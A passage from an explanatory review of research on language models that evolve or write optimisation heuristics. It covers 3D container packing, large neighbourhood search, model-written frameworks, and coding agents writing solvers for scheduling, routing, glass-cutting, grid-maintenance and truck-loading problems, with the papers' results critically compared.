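The best evolved heuristic clearly beat first fit, which takes the boxes from largest to smallest and puts each in the first place where it fits. It tied with a method from 1988, needed one more container than S-GRASP, and used 10.7% more containers than the exact solver.

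But that heuristic was the best of six. The three 60-second runs produced totals of 763, 776 and 804, so a typical run was a little worse than S-GRASP. On the held-out instances, the evolved heuristics were on average worse than even first fit. They beat first fit on average overall only because of their results on the 20 instances on which they had evolved.

Quan and colleagues see signs of overfitting. The best heuristic used 7.6% more containers than the exact solver on the training instances and 15.4% more on the held-out ones. But S-GRASP's excess grew at least as much, from 6.8% to 16.1%, although no search had fitted it to the 20 training instances. The researchers split the benchmark by its original order rather than at random, so the later instances may be harder for greedy methods. These results don't show whether the heuristic did worse because of overfitting or because the held-out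 instances were harder.

Giving the programs six times as long did not help either. Quan and colleagues infer that the kind of heuristic, rather than the time limit, was holding the search back.

### What evolution changed

The search began with near-identical rules that packed the largest box first. Later generations of programs used more elaborate formulas to choose the next box. One multiplied a box's volume by the number of copies left to pack. Another divided the volume by the sum of the three side lengths, to favour boxes close to a cube.

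The programs also changed how they chose a position. Early programs took the first valid position, while later ones compared all the positions they had found and took the best. Some preferred positions that left small gaps or kept the load low, and others preferred those where the box touched as many surfaces as possible. Beyond this, Quan and colleagues found no new structure, and they don't report how many programs tried to create one.

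In particular, the model never came up with wall-building, which fills a container with one upright slab of identical boxes after another. People have long used this method, and it suits a problem with dozens of copies of each box. S-GRASP builds walls and chooses them partly by how useful the remaining spaces are, but it beat the best evolved heuristic by only one container, so wall-building gave a greedy method little advantage on this benchmark.

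One of the better evolved programs shows the usual design. It goes through every box type, container and orientation, and tries positions at the corners of boxes already packed. It discards the invalid placements, scores the rest and takes the highest. The model had in effect rebuilt the kind of framework that people supplied in FunSearch, with a scoring function inside it:

score = 0.9 × v + 0.05 × q + 0.05 × a

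Here v is the box's share of the container's volume, q is the number of copies still to pack, and a is the number of container walls the box touches plus the number of faces of other boxes that line up with its own.

The model wrongly described this program as one that "prioritizes filling trucks completely by maximizing volume utilization" and reduces the influence of quantity. Since v is a fraction and q is often in the dozens, the quantity term usually outweighs the volume term despite its small weight. Suppose one type of box fills 20% of a container and has 20 copies left, while another fills 10% and has 40 left. Without the last term, their scores are 0.18 + 1.00 = 1.18 and 0.09 + 2.00 = 2.09, so the smaller box goes first. EoH evolves these descriptions together with the code, and this one would have misled any person or model that relied on it.

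### Moving the score into a human-built search

Quan and colleagues suspected that the scoring function was better than the greedy loop around it. To test this, they moved the best one into a two-stage metaheuristic that Eley, a packing researcher, had published in 2003. It works as follows:

1. **Pack at random, guided by the score.** At each step, the program scores the available choices and makes a shortlist of those close to the top. If the highest score is s_max and the lowest is s_min, the shortlist contains every choice that scores at least s_max − β(s_max − s_min). The program picks one of these at random. With scores of 10, 9, 6 and 0 and β = 0.15, the cut-off is 8.5, so it picks either the 10 or the 9.
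2. **Repeat.** Hundreds of runs produce hundreds of different packings. Each full container in them is a pattern, meaning a combination of boxes that is known to fit.
3. **Choose the best patterns.** An exact method called set partitioning then finds the smallest group of patterns that together hold every box. The patterns can come from different runs.

The last step can repair mistakes that a greedy method cannot undo. Suppose an order has four large boxes and six small ones. One run packs three large and two small boxes in the first container, four small in the second, and one large in the third. Another run packs two large and two small, then one large and four small, then one large. The first container from the first run and the second container from the second run together hold the whole order, so it needs two containers instead of three.

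For comparison, the researchers ran the same metaheuristic with S-GRASP as the guide, and again with purely random choices:

| Guide for the search | Runs in the pool | Training | Held-out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's scoring function | 401 | 410.0 | 284.3 | 694.3 |
| S-GRASP | 5,001 | 413.0 | 286.7 | 699.7 |
| Random choice | 10,000 | 414.0 | 300.0 | 714.0 |

With no guidance, the human-built search used 49 fewer containers than the best evolved heuristic in its greedy loop. Adding the model's scoring function saved about 20 more. As with 2-opt on random tours, a better search procedure made more difference than a better rule for choosing the next step. The combination used 694.3 containers in total, less than 1% above the exact solver's 689. On one instance, it used 12 containers where the exact solver used 13, so 689 isn't quite the minimum.

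The unequal pools don't cast doubt on the model's lead over S-GRASP, because extra patterns can never make the best selection worse and the model's scoring function had by far the fewest runs. Quan and colleagues don't report how long each run took, so the pool sizes can't establish their suggestion that the function was also more efficient. The lead is small, at 0.8%, and rests on a single evolved function, but it is still good evidence that a cheap model can write a component at least as useful as a respectable human-written one.

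### Adding stability and separation

The results were worse under the practical constraints. The table gives mean totals for all 47 instances, with the excess over the exact solver in brackets.

| Constraints | Evolved greedy heuristic | Model's score in the human search | Best human heuristic listed | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 777.3 (12.8%) | 694.3 (0.8%) | 691 | 689 |
| Stability | 774.6 (11.8%) | 700.7 (1.1%) | 693 | 693 |
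| Separation | 807.0 (12.9%) | 738.0 (3.2%) | 725 | 715 |
| Both | 831.0 (15.4%) | 746.0 (3.6%) | none | 720 |

The hybrid got worse as constraints were added, mostly because of separation. Quan and colleagues write that the greedy heuristics did too, but these were already far behind the exact solver, and neither constraint alone noticeably increased their excess. Their excess was higher with both constraints together mainly because one run used 884 containers. The other two runs used 802 and 806, about 12% more than the exact solver.

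The programs handled every constraint by filtering out forbidden placements and scoring the rest. This may explain why the separation constraint reduced performance so much. Once a container holds a box of one type, the filter permanently excludes the incompatible type from it, so it helps to plan early which containers will take which type. A rule that scores one placement at a time has no obvious way to do that.

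Quan and colleagues blame the narrow focus on scoring and call the result brittle. But their data do not isolate the cause, because they did not run the human search with S-GRASP's guidance, or with random choices, on the constrained problems. Those hybrids might have declined just as much, which would suggest that the search caused the decline.

### Are scoring functions a natural limit?

Quan and colleagues write in their abstract that the emphasis on scoring functions in earlier work may reflect "a natural limitation of LLM capabilities" rather than a principled strategy. This explanation is hard to accept because people chose what the model would write. Liu and colleagues, for example, defined EoH's bin-packing task as designing "the scoring function for assigning items". FunSearch's better results with a fixed framework do fit the idea that models of the time struggled with larger programs,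 but people also made the decision to fix that framework.

The model had more freedom in the 3D packing runs, but the prompt's constraints removed much of it. The prompt specified an algorithm that selects one box, one orientation and one position at each step. It also included instructions to split the work into helper methods, with examples such as "selecting an item" and "evaluating placements". A method that evaluates placements is a scoring function. Quan and colleagues saw the most evolution in the choice of the next box and the evaluation of its position, both of which were among the prompt's examples.

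Any rule that picks one placement from a list can be rewritten as a scoring function that gives the chosen placement a 1 and all the others a 0. Even a sophisticated planner would therefore count as a scoring function if the interface had it return one placement per call. So the finding has to be about the kind of code the model wrote, which was short formulas about the next box instead of plans for many boxes.

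Such plans were possible but awkward. To build a wall, the function would have had to store a plan between calls or work out from the coordinates which wall it was building. It also had little time. For an instance with 100 boxes, the 10-second limit allowed only about 5 milliseconds per placement, and the longer limit allowed 30. Longer runs did not help the programs that Quan and colleagues evolved, but that is weak evidence about more ambitious programs, which would have needed the time more.

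The search may also have removed ambitious programs before they could improve, because long programs with complicated logic crash more often and slow ones run out of time. The model may well have preferred simple rules, as Quan and colleagues believe, and the near-identical first population fits that view. But simple rules were also the most likely to survive, and the researchers do not report how the failed programs were designed, except to suggest that the slow ones may have been exhaustive grid searches.

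Models have changed more than the scoring when the task allowed it. In Sun and colleagues' benchmark, a program receives a whole instance and returns a whole solution. Over 64 rounds on the travelling salesman problem, o3-mini changed the search procedure: it sped up its data structures, added random disturbances to escape from poor tours, and then brought in simulated annealing. Sun and colleagues point out that all these techniques were already well known. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances* (2026), coding agents changed the formulation of a scheduling problem when the standard one gave poor results, though some runs in the study had human help.

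Quan and colleagues say it is uncertain whether their observations hold for stronger models or other problems. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that Gemini 2.0 Flash, working one box at a time in short runs, improved its scoring formulas and left the rest of the algorithm almost unchanged. They did not run the most direct test of the broader claim, which would keep the same model and constraint checks but have the model return a complete packing, without the suggested helper methods.

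## Can evolutionary search be extended from one function to a whole algorithm?

Evolutionary search can be extended to a whole algorithm, but so far researchers have mostly done this gradually. They have kept the kind of search loop that FunSearch and EoH use and let it change more of the algorithm. Some systems evolve several components of one framework, while others let the model choose the framework or write the complete program. In most controlled comparisons, the extra freedom improved the results, but a single well-chosen component often produced most of the gain. In nearly every system, people supplied working code to start from.

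### Why larger programs are harder to evolve

A scoring function is a few lines long and fits into a framework that already works, whereas a complete algorithm has many parts that depend on one another. *DGA2D* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists three difficulties that follow from this. Generated programs become less reliable, because one faulty part can make the rest fail. Good programs are rare among the enormous number of possible ones. And a test returns a single score for the whole program, which makes it hard to tell which change caused an improvement.

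Reliability falls quickly as the number of parts grows. If seven parts each work 90% of the time and fail independently, all seven work only 48% of the time. Testing also takes longer, because a search procedure may have to run for hundreds of steps before its quality can be measured.

Populations also tend to converge on one kind of program, a problem that FunSearch's islands were meant to reduce. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) observe in *CDEoH* that heuristics fall into types, such as greedy methods and dynamic programming, each with its own performance ceiling. A type that scores poorly at first may therefore disappear, even if it would have done better after more work.

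### Evolving destroy and repair functions as pairs

Large neighbourhood search repeatedly removes part of a solution and reinserts it, so its destroy and repair functions have to suit each other. If the destroy function removes cities scattered across the map, most of them have few sensible positions other than their old ones. Removing a cluster of neighbouring cities allows more new arrangements, but a repair function that inserts them one by one may still rebuild the old tour.

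Zhao, Wang and Zeng (2026), in *G-LNS*, used DeepSeek-V3.2 to evolve both the destroy and the repair functions. Their system keeps five of each kind, and the search picks one of each at every step. The pair gets 1.5 points for the best solution so far, 1.2 for one that only improves on the current solution, 0.8 for a worse one that the search accepts, and 0.1 for one that it rejects. The system adds these points to each function's total and to the pair's total. It then discards the two lowest-scoring functions of each kind, and the model writes replacements. In one of the prompts, the system gives the model the pair with the highest total and has it write new versions of both functions, with the repair function written to fit the destroy function.

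People wrote the surrounding search, which uses simulated annealing to decide which solutions to accept. They also fixed the share of the solution to remove at 20% and supplied a few simple starting functions. The most useful baseline is therefore the same type of search with standard human-written functions. On maps of 50 cities, that baseline had a gap of 5.65% and G-LNS had a gap of 0.37%. On vehicle-routing problems with 50 customers, the gaps were 4.26% and 1.29%.

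Rewriting two functions together accounts for only part of the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues removed the prompt that does this, the gaps rose to 1.24% and 1.87%, but about four-fifths of the improvement over the standard functions remained. Removing the prompts that revise one function at a time worsened the results slightly more.

G-LNS had a much larger lead over FunSearch and EoH, which both had gaps of about 15% on the 50-city maps. But much of that lead comes from the human-built search, because FunSearch and EoH wrote rules for greedy construction. G-LNS had a stronger result on routing problems with 200 customers, where its routes were 1.3% shorter in total than those from OR-Tools, Google's optimisation software. Both took roughly five seconds per problem.

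### Evolving seven components

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Driven Full-Component Evolution of Adaptive Large Neighborhood Search*, opened up almost everything inside this framework. The adaptive version keeps several destroy and repair functions and favours those that have worked well. Yu and colleagues divided it into seven components:

- the method for building the first solution
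- the destroy functions
- the repair functions
- the rule that picks among these functions
- the rule that updates their weights
- the rule for accepting a worse solution
- the control of how much to destroy

Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each component over 300 generations, starting from a standard human-designed version. People still set the overall cycle and what each component receives and returns.

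A 1,000-step run of the hand-made algorithm took an average of 39 seconds on the small TSP training maps and nearly five minutes on the medium ones. To save time, each candidate first ran for 500 steps on small instances, and only those that ranked in the top 20% of all candidates so far went on to the full test. The score also included a penalty for slow code.

The human-designed baseline was a textbook version of the algorithm with carefully tuned settings, much weaker than a leading solver. On large held-out TSP maps, the evolved algorithm had a gap of 1.84% after 1,000 steps, compared with 4.18% for the baseline, and ran in less than four minutes instead of 79. The baseline removes half the cities at every step, however large the map, which probably explains much of the difference in speed. On large held-out vehicle-routing instances, the evolved algorithm had a gap of 2.74%, compared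 with 11.97% for the baseline.

Yu and colleagues also added the evolved components to the hand-made algorithm one at a time. On the TSP training maps, the new destroy functions alone reduced the gap from 1.85% to 0.49%, while all seven components together reduced it to 0.35%. The destroy functions accounted for 91% of the improvement. Evolving all seven components took seven times as many generations, so some of the remaining 9% may come from the longer search.

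### Why good components can fail together

In these runs, Yu and colleagues evolved each of the seven components separately, keeping the other six in their hand-made form, and then combined the best version of each. This procedure does not test whether these versions work well together.

Better individual components did not always make a better complete algorithm. In one experiment, the researchers replaced their single general prompt with several expert roles, such as an operations researcher and a physicist. When they added components to the hand-made TSP algorithm one at a time, those from the expert prompts beat those from the general prompt in 13 of 14 comparisons. But when they assembled the same components into a complete algorithm, the ones from the expert prompts did worse on every group of TSP maps and under every limit on steps or time.

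One evolved component helped the hand-made algorithm but hurt the fully evolved one. With 60 seconds per map, an evolved control for the amount of destruction reduced the hand-made algorithm's gap from 2.61% to 1.08%. In the fully evolved algorithm, replacing this control with the old fixed rule reduced the gap from 0.40% to 0.19%. Yu and colleagues warn that they did their timed runs in separate batches, so the results may not be exactly comparable, but that alone probably doesn't explain an effect this large.

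Such a reversal could happen, for example, if the hand-made search explores too little and keeps returning to the same few tours. One evolutionary run might fix this by destroying more of the tour at each step, and another by accepting worse tours more often. Either change helps by itself, but with both, the search may explore so widely that it never converges on a good tour.

One remedy is to evolve the components in sequence and test each new one alongside those already chosen. On large held-out TSP maps, this reduced the gap after 1,000 steps from 1.84% to 1.62%, but on large vehicle-routing instances it raised the gap from 2.74% to 3.54%. Sequential evolution also takes much longer, because the seven searches can't run at the same time. Components chosen early can't be adapted to later ones.

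*MOTIF* (Nguyen, Dao and colleagues, 2026) added a second round that allows this. Two agents, both running GPT-4o-mini, take turns rewriting a component, and each tries to beat the other's version. The prompt contains only that component in the first round and the whole algorithm in the second, when the agents revise every component again. On 100-city maps, the second round lowered the gap only slightly, from 5.72% to 5.21% in one framework and from 2.82% to 2.73% in another, and neither difference is much larger than the variation between the three runs.

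Nguyen and colleagues also compared single components with combinations, using a simple solver that builds a solution, destroys part of it and repairs it. The table below shows their results beside those of Yu and colleagues. The last column gives the improvement from the best single component as a share of the improvement from all the components together (seven for Yu and colleagues, three for Nguyen and colleagues).

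| Study | Problem | Best single component | Share of the full improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | TSP | Destroy | 91% |
| Yu and colleagues | Vehicle routing | Repair | 79% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | TSP, 200 cities | Repair | 97% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Vehicle routing, 200 customers | Destroy | 52% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Bin packing, 200 items | Destroy | 98% |

Evolving several components together clearly helped in vehicle routing and added little elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues write that tuning two or more components consistently beats tuning one. In their results for 200-city tours, however, evolving the destroying rule alone improved on the human baseline by 8.2%, while evolving it together with the building rule improved on the baseline by 5.8%.

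There is still a good argument for freeing more than one component. The best component to free differed between problems, and even between the two studies of the same problem, so a designer who frees only one has to guess which.

### Letting the model choose the framework

All these systems kept a human-built search around the model's code. Thach, Huynh and Chan (2027), in *ReFrame*, a paper for a conference in February 2027, had the model write the surrounding code as well. They treat a framework as a pair of translations. A function f turns a problem instance x into the input for a heuristic h, and a function g turns the heuristic's output back into a solution, so the complete solver computes

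g(h(f(x)))

In greedy tour construction, for example, f provides the distances and the unfinished tour, h chooses the next city, and g joins the chosen cities into a tour. EoH evolves h and uses human-written f and g, while ReFrame has the model write all three.

In one run on vehicle routing, the model translated the problem into dividing weighted points into groups below a weight limit and then ordering the points in each group. Customers become points, their order sizes become weights, and g turns each group back into a vehicle's route. The model proposes ten such translations, and the system keeps the best three. EoH then evolves heuristics for all three at once, and an idea that worked under one translation can be a parent for a heuristic under another. When scores under a translation stop improving, the model rewrites that translation's f and g.

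People write a description of the problem and a function that checks whether a solution is valid. Together, these took a median of 38 lines per problem by Thach and colleagues' count, compared with 226 for a typical earlier system. They acknowledge that line counts measure effort poorly, because writing the validity check requires an exact understanding of the problem.

The clearest test of the added freedom is to run EoH with GPT-4o-mini in both kinds of framework. The human-built framework is ant colony optimisation, which builds many solutions semi-randomly and gradually favours choices that appeared in good ones.

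| Average length or cost | Human-built framework | Model-written framework | Strong reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSP, 100 cities | 8.26 | 8.04 | 7.76 |
| Vehicle routing, 50 customers | 9.36 | 9.83 | 8.15 |

The model's framework was better for the TSP and worse for vehicle routing. Three other search loops showed the same pattern on these two tests. ReFrame also did worse than EoH with its usual framework on online bin packing, where the rules of the problem leave little choice of structure. When OpenAI's o3-mini replaced GPT-4o-mini, ReFrame's routing heuristic came within 1.6% of HGS, a leading human-designed solver, on problems with 100 customers. Because o3-mini wrote both the translations and the heuristics, this result doesn't show whether GPT-4o-mini's translations or its heuristics had limited its performance.

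Without a hand-built framework, whether solutions are valid depends on the model's translations. When vehicle capacity was the only constraint, 99.4% of the solutions to held-out instances were valid. Adding strict delivery times reduced this to 57.4%, and requiring each pickup to come before its delivery reduced it to 23.1%. With o3-mini, the last two figures rose to 86.2% and 41.8%.

Thach and colleagues examined 50 of the failures under strict delivery times, and in 27 of them f had left out the times. If a customer accepts deliveries only between nine and ten, but the translated problem contains only positions and weights, no heuristic for that problem can account for the delivery time. Once pickups were added, the most common fault was that the model had chosen a target problem that could not express the constraint. Better code for f and g would not have fixed this.

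On real delivery routes from Amazon, a human-written repair step of about 30 lines made every solution valid. The heuristic designed with o3-mini then matched OR-Tools on route duration, with 394 minutes compared to 396 for OR-Tools. However, the repair step restored part of the framework that ReFrame was meant to replace.

### Evolving the order of the steps

In DGA2D, Zhao and colleagues also let the structure of the algorithm evolve, but they built it from smaller pieces. The system stores a network of operations, such as constructing a solution or improving it by local moves, with several alternative pieces of code for each. A walk through the network from input to output defines an algorithm, and the walk may repeat operations, such as an improvement step. The model rewrites the weakest operations and proposes new connections to replace bad ones.

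People supply the evaluator and a fixed library of operations taken from existing algorithms and the research literature. The model has a great deal of freedom over the algorithm's structure, but it picks its starting set of operations from this library, so it begins with building blocks that people designed. Zhao and colleagues list sensitivity to this starting set among the system's limitations.

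DGA2D deals with credit by scoring pairs of consecutive steps. Let R be the number of standard deviations by which an algorithm's score lies above or below the average of its generation. Every pair of consecutive steps in the algorithm then updates its credit Q:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × R

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the credit changes. If α is 0.2 and a pair with a credit of 0.5 appears in an algorithm with R = 1.5, the pair's new credit is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.7.

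Scoring pairs makes sense because a step's value depends on the steps before it. If the Clarke–Wright rule and 2-opt were scored separately, for example, both could score highly even though they work poorly together.

An ablation supports this choice. On the TSP, separate credits gave a gap of 10.7% and credits for pairs gave 7.1%. Considering more history widened the gap again, to 8.5% with two preceding steps and 19.8% with the entire sequence, probably because there was too little data. Twenty pieces of code form 400 ordered pairs but 8,000 ordered triples, and most of the triples would never come up in a search of this size.

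Another ablation gives the most direct evidence that structural freedom helps. Zhao and colleagues compared four rules for combining operations, with the same search and testing budgets for each. The table shows the average gaps over ten runs:

| Structure allowed | Vehicle routing | Flexible job shop | Independent set | Container loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 8.62% | 12.07% | 9.06% | 1.32% |
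| Linear sequence | 0.99% | 8.45% | 8.86% | 0.98% |
| Network without loops | 1.09% | 5.34% | 6.95% | 0.85% |
| Network with loops | 0.89% | 5.07% | 6.46% | 0.71% |

In a flexible job shop, each operation can run on any of several machines. The independent-set problem asks for the largest set of points in a network with no two linked. Letting the structure change helped on every problem. Nearly all of the gain in vehicle routing came from the first relaxation, and allowing loops made little difference on any problem.

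The comparison with other methods needs more care. These are the average gaps on held-out instances, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the model in both of the first two rows:

| | TSP | Flexible job shop | Independent set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four other model-based systems | 18.50% | 21.60% | 15.16% |
| DGA2D | 4.70% | 6.54% | 6.61% |
| OR-Tools | 0.76% | 8.82% | 7.45% |
| Iterated local search | 0.48% | 11.31% | 8.41% |

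EoH, one of the four other systems, had a gap of 20.1% on the TSP. It had reached 0.28% on standard maps inside guided local search, even with the much older GPT-3.5. The test maps may differ, but a gap of 20% is typical of greedy construction, so the weak frameworks around these systems probably explain much of DGA2D's lead over them. The human-designed methods are a better comparison. DGA2D beat both on two of the three problems, but on the TSP it lost badly to iterated local search, a simple metaheuristic that repeatedly disturbs a solution and improves it again.

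### Editing whole files

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in 2025, edits program files. Thach and colleagues explain that the user supplies a program, marks the regions that may change and writes an evaluator. A group of language models then proposes edits to the marked regions, and the evaluator scores each new version. OpenEvolve, an open-source system, works the same way.

How much the model can change depends on where the user puts the marks. If they enclose one scoring function, the model can change only that function, as in FunSearch. If they enclose everything between reading the instance and returning the answer, the model can redesign the whole solver. When Thach and colleagues ran OpenEvolve with ReFrame's frameworks, the marks enclosed only the heuristic h. OpenEvolve produced shorter tours than EoH on 100-city maps (7.85 against 8.04), but both systems were changing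 only h. The result is therefore evidence for OpenEvolve's loop, but it does not measure the value of editing a whole file.

Systems of this kind also require more human work at the start. AlphaEvolve needs a complete initial program that already solves the problem, while FunSearch can begin with a trivial function. Thach and colleagues counted a median of 297 human-written lines per problem for OpenEvolve, compared with 165 for FunSearch. Starting with a working program makes the search more reliable, because a failed edit leaves the previous version intact. But the search then begins from a human design, and example code can strongly influence what a model writes next.

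### Evolving complete programs

LLaMEA needs less code at the start. It has a model write complete optimisers, each as a Python class with its own variables and functions. The original version was for continuous black-box optimisation, which means finding the numbers that minimise a function by testing points, without seeing its formula. *In-the-loop Hyper-Parameter Optimization for LLM-Based Automated Design of Heuristics* (van Stein, Vermetten and Bäck, 2024) describes how people supply a task description, one example algorithm and an evaluator. The search keeps only the best program so far. In each round, the model receives that program with its score and either refines or redesigns it. If the new program crashes, the model receives the error message.

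Van Stein and colleagues report that LLaMEA produced optimisers that beat two established human-designed methods, CMA-ES and differential evolution, on benchmark functions. This is whole-algorithm design, but the setting avoids one of the main difficulties because the problems had no constraints, so a program could hardly return an invalid answer.

LLaMEA also used many of its model calls to change numbers in programs whose structure stayed the same. The 2024 version uses SMAC, an automatic configurator, for this work. The model writes the algorithm and lists its parameters with their permitted ranges, and SMAC tunes them before the loop compares the algorithm with the current best.

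Tuning the parameters first also makes selection fairer, because it then depends on a program's structure rather than on the model's first guess at the numbers. Suppose the current best program is a simple local search with a gap of 5%, and the model replaces it with simulated annealing. If the starting temperature is far too high, the new program might have a gap of 9%, and the loop would reject it, even though it might have reached 3% with a good temperature. On bin packing, black-box optimisation and the TSP, van Stein and colleagues report results as good as or better than those of existing model-based systems, with far fewer model calls, although every candidate needs many more test runs.

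ATLAS, by Yazdani and colleagues, evolves whole programs for combinatorial problems. It uses quality-diversity search, which keeps the best program of each kind, not just the best overall, to prevent the population from converging on similar programs. It groups programs into kinds by comparing their embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar programs close together.

Yu and colleagues used another form of quality-diversity search for their seven components. They sorted candidates into a grid by behaviour, including how consistent the results were across instances, and kept the best ones in different parts of the grid. A component with a gap of 2% could survive alongside one with a gap of 1% if it behaved differently. Their ablations removed evolved components but kept the grid, so they don't measure how much the grid contributed.

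CDEoH uses the language model to label each program by type. To select the next generation, it first considers the best program of each type, then fills the remaining places using a score that combines performance with diversity. It also sends failed programs back for repair, so that a promising new type isn't lost to a small coding error. Wang and colleagues report more stable searches and better average results on two design tasks, and their ablations suggest that the type labels matter for diversity. One of the tasks was online bin packing, where each candidate is only a short scoring rule. Complete solvers would be harder to label, since one program may build a solution greedily, improve it by local search and finish with an exact method.

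## How good are the solvers that coding agents write from scratch?

Coding agents can write solvers without the starting code and human-built search loop that nearly all of the evolutionary systems relied on. Lv and colleagues had three agents write solvers from scratch for five hard problems and compared them with solvers that people had written. On flow-shop scheduling, all three agents clearly beat a basic human method. On maintenance planning for an electricity grid, two of them beat a published human method. On the travelling salesman problem, glass cutting and truck loading, their programs returned valid solutions in every run, but these were much worse than the expert solvers' solutions.

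### The five problems

The first problem, flow-shop scheduling, is again to order the jobs so that the last one finishes as early as possible. A job can start on a machine once it has left the previous machine and the machine has finished the previous job. If C(k, l) is the time at which the kth job finishes on machine l, and p(k, l) is how long it takes there, then

C(k, l) = max(C(k − 1, l), C(k, l − 1)) + p(k, l)

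with C equal to zero when k or l is zero. Suppose that job X takes one hour on the first machine and four on the second, while job Y takes four and then one. Starting with X finishes everything after six hours, and starting with Y takes nine. The held-out instances have 300 to 800 jobs and 20, 40 or 60 machines.

The second problem is the travelling salesman problem, on the large maps described earlier. The other three come from the ROADEF/EURO Challenge, a contest in which companies set real planning problems for optimisation researchers.

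**Glass cutting (2018).** The glassmaker Saint-Gobain needs to cut rectangular panes from large plates. Libralesso and Fontan (2020), in *An anytime tree search algorithm for the 2018 ROADEF/EURO challenge glass cutting*, give the plate size as 6 by 3.21 metres. Each cut must run right across the piece of glass, and a solver may use at most four stages of cuts. Panes must avoid the defects in each plate, and most of them must come out in a set order. The score is the percentage of the glass used that does not end up in a pane. If A is the total area of the panes and L the area lost, it is

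waste = 100 × L / (A + L)

The reusable part of the last plate does not count as lost.

**Grid maintenance (2020).** The French grid operator RTE must choose a starting time for each maintenance job. The work in progress must use neither too much nor too little of each resource, and some pairs of jobs must not overlap in certain seasons. Taking equipment out of service adds risk, which depends on what else happens on the grid, so RTE supplies many scenarios for each period. The score for a period is

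α × m + (1 − α) × max(0, q − m)

where m is the average risk over the scenarios, q is the risk in a bad scenario, and α sets the balance between them. The solver tries to minimise the average score over all periods.

**Truck loading (2022).** The carmaker Renault collects parts from its suppliers. A solver groups items into stacks, assigns the stacks to trucks and places them on the truck floor. It must respect delivery times, stacking rules, the order of the stops and the weight limit on each axle. Fuller trucks reduce transport costs, but they can bring parts in early, which adds storage costs.

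### What people supplied

The three agents were Kimi-code running Kimi K3, Zcode running GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek Harness running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A fourth agent, Codex with GPT-6 Astra, only improved existing solvers for the first two problems, and none of the agents used a model from Anthropic or Google. The from-scratch results are therefore weak evidence about what the strongest models can do.

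Each agent also had a scoring script and a document with the rules. Lv and colleagues reproduce the document that Kimi received for flow-shop scheduling. Its rules let the agent choose the algorithm but prohibited it from obtaining an existing solver or storing answers to particular instances. The agent also had to record its decisions and keep going if progress stalled early. The document did contain one hint, since it mentioned that "iterated greedy", a well-known method for this problem, was not required.

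The rules allowed 50 full evaluations, each running one version of the program on every training instance. For flow-shop scheduling, that meant 600 runs and about 30 hours of processor time. The agents could also run smaller tests between evaluations. After the last evaluation, each agent chose its best program from the training results, and the researchers ran that program unchanged on the held-out instances. A run could last up to 48 minutes in flow-shop scheduling, an hour on the travelling salesman and glass problems, 15 minutes in grid maintenance, and 15 or 25 minutes in truck loading.

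The researchers ran each finished program three or ten times per instance, but they report only one completed development campaign per agent and problem. An agent that started with a poor idea did not get another campaign, so the ranking of the agents could easily change if someone repeated the study. The exception was DeepSeek on glass cutting, where the reported result comes from a new campaign after an earlier one failed.

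The human solvers varied a great deal in strength:

| Problem | Human reference | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Flow shop | Iterated greedy | A basic version of a method published in 2007 |
| Travelling salesman | GA-EAX with a population of 100 | A leading specialist solver in a good configuration |
| Glass cutting | A solver based on Libralesso and Fontan's | Won the contest against 63 other entrants |
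| Grid maintenance | J49, an adaptive large neighbourhood search | About 3% above the best contest results, with many failed runs |
| Truck loading | The solver of team S46, adapted to free software | Came sixth in the contest |

### Results on the held-out instances

Lower numbers are better, except in the two rows that count valid runs.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Human reference |
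|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow shop, gap | −0.22% | −0.45% | −0.46% | 2.05% |
| Travelling salesman, gap | 0.73% | 2.20% | 0.40% | 0.014% |
| Glass cutting, waste | 27.4% | 18.7% | 23.4% | 5.3% |
| Grid maintenance, risk score | 16,696 | 17,888 | 16,740 | 17,166 |
| Grid maintenance, valid runs out of 45 | 44 | 45 | 45 | 24 |
| Truck loading, gap | 21.7% | 63.4% | 34.1% | 0.42% |
| Truck loading, valid runs out of 315 | 315 | 315 | 315 | 271 |

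On the first three problems, every solver gave valid answers in every run. Lv and colleagues compared quality only on instances where all the solvers gave valid answers in every run, so the risk scores cover six of the 15 grid instances and the truck gaps cover 83 of the 105 truck instances. The comparison leaves out the instances on which the human solvers failed.

Many of the negative gaps in flow-shop scheduling are probably not new records. *Iterative beam search algorithms for the permutation flowshop* (Libralesso, Focke and colleagues, 2020) had already reported better schedules than any previously known for 105 of the 160 unsolved instances in this benchmark. It also reports that an exact method had solved almost all the large instances with 20 machines to optimality. At least one from-scratch program beat the study's reference value on eight of the ten instances with 800 jobs and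 20 machines. Since no schedule can beat an optimal one, most of those reference values must be out of date. The from-scratch programs still beat the two human solvers in the study by a wide margin; the second of these is a basic large neighbourhood search with a gap of 2.35%. But Libralesso and colleagues name several stronger human methods, and nobody has compared the agents' programs with those under equal conditions.

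On the travelling salesman problem, DeepSeek's average gap of 0.40% is respectable for maps of this size, but it is 28 times that of the human-built solver. None of the agents' 630 runs found a best-known tour.

In glass cutting, the differences would cost a factory a lot of money. To produce 100 square metres of panes, the champion's plans use about 106 square metres of glass, GLM's 123 and Kimi's 138.

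In grid maintenance, Kimi and DeepSeek produced better schedules than the human solver, and GLM produced worse ones. The human solver's average risk on the six instances was 3.2% above the contest's best results, compared with roughly 1% for Kimi and DeepSeek and about 7% for GLM. Some of those best results came from runs of 90 minutes instead of 15. Kimi's and GLM's solvers used about four times as much processor time as the human solver, which ran on a single thread. DeepSeek's solver used about as much as the human solver, so extra computing cannot explain why it beat the human solver.

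Results varied most on truck loading. Kimi came within 0.4% of the best contest cost on two of the smallest instances, but exceeded it by more than 50% on several others. On one instance, GLM's plan cost three times as much as the best one from the contest.

Lv and colleagues conclude that agents do well on problems with a relatively simple structure and struggle as constraints interact. That fits glass cutting and truck loading, where the agents were far behind, even though the truck-loading reference was only a sixth-placed entry. It fits the other problems less well. The agents lost on the travelling salesman problem, which has almost no constraints, but two of them won on grid maintenance, which has many. The strength of the human solver explains these two results better than the difficulty of the problem does.

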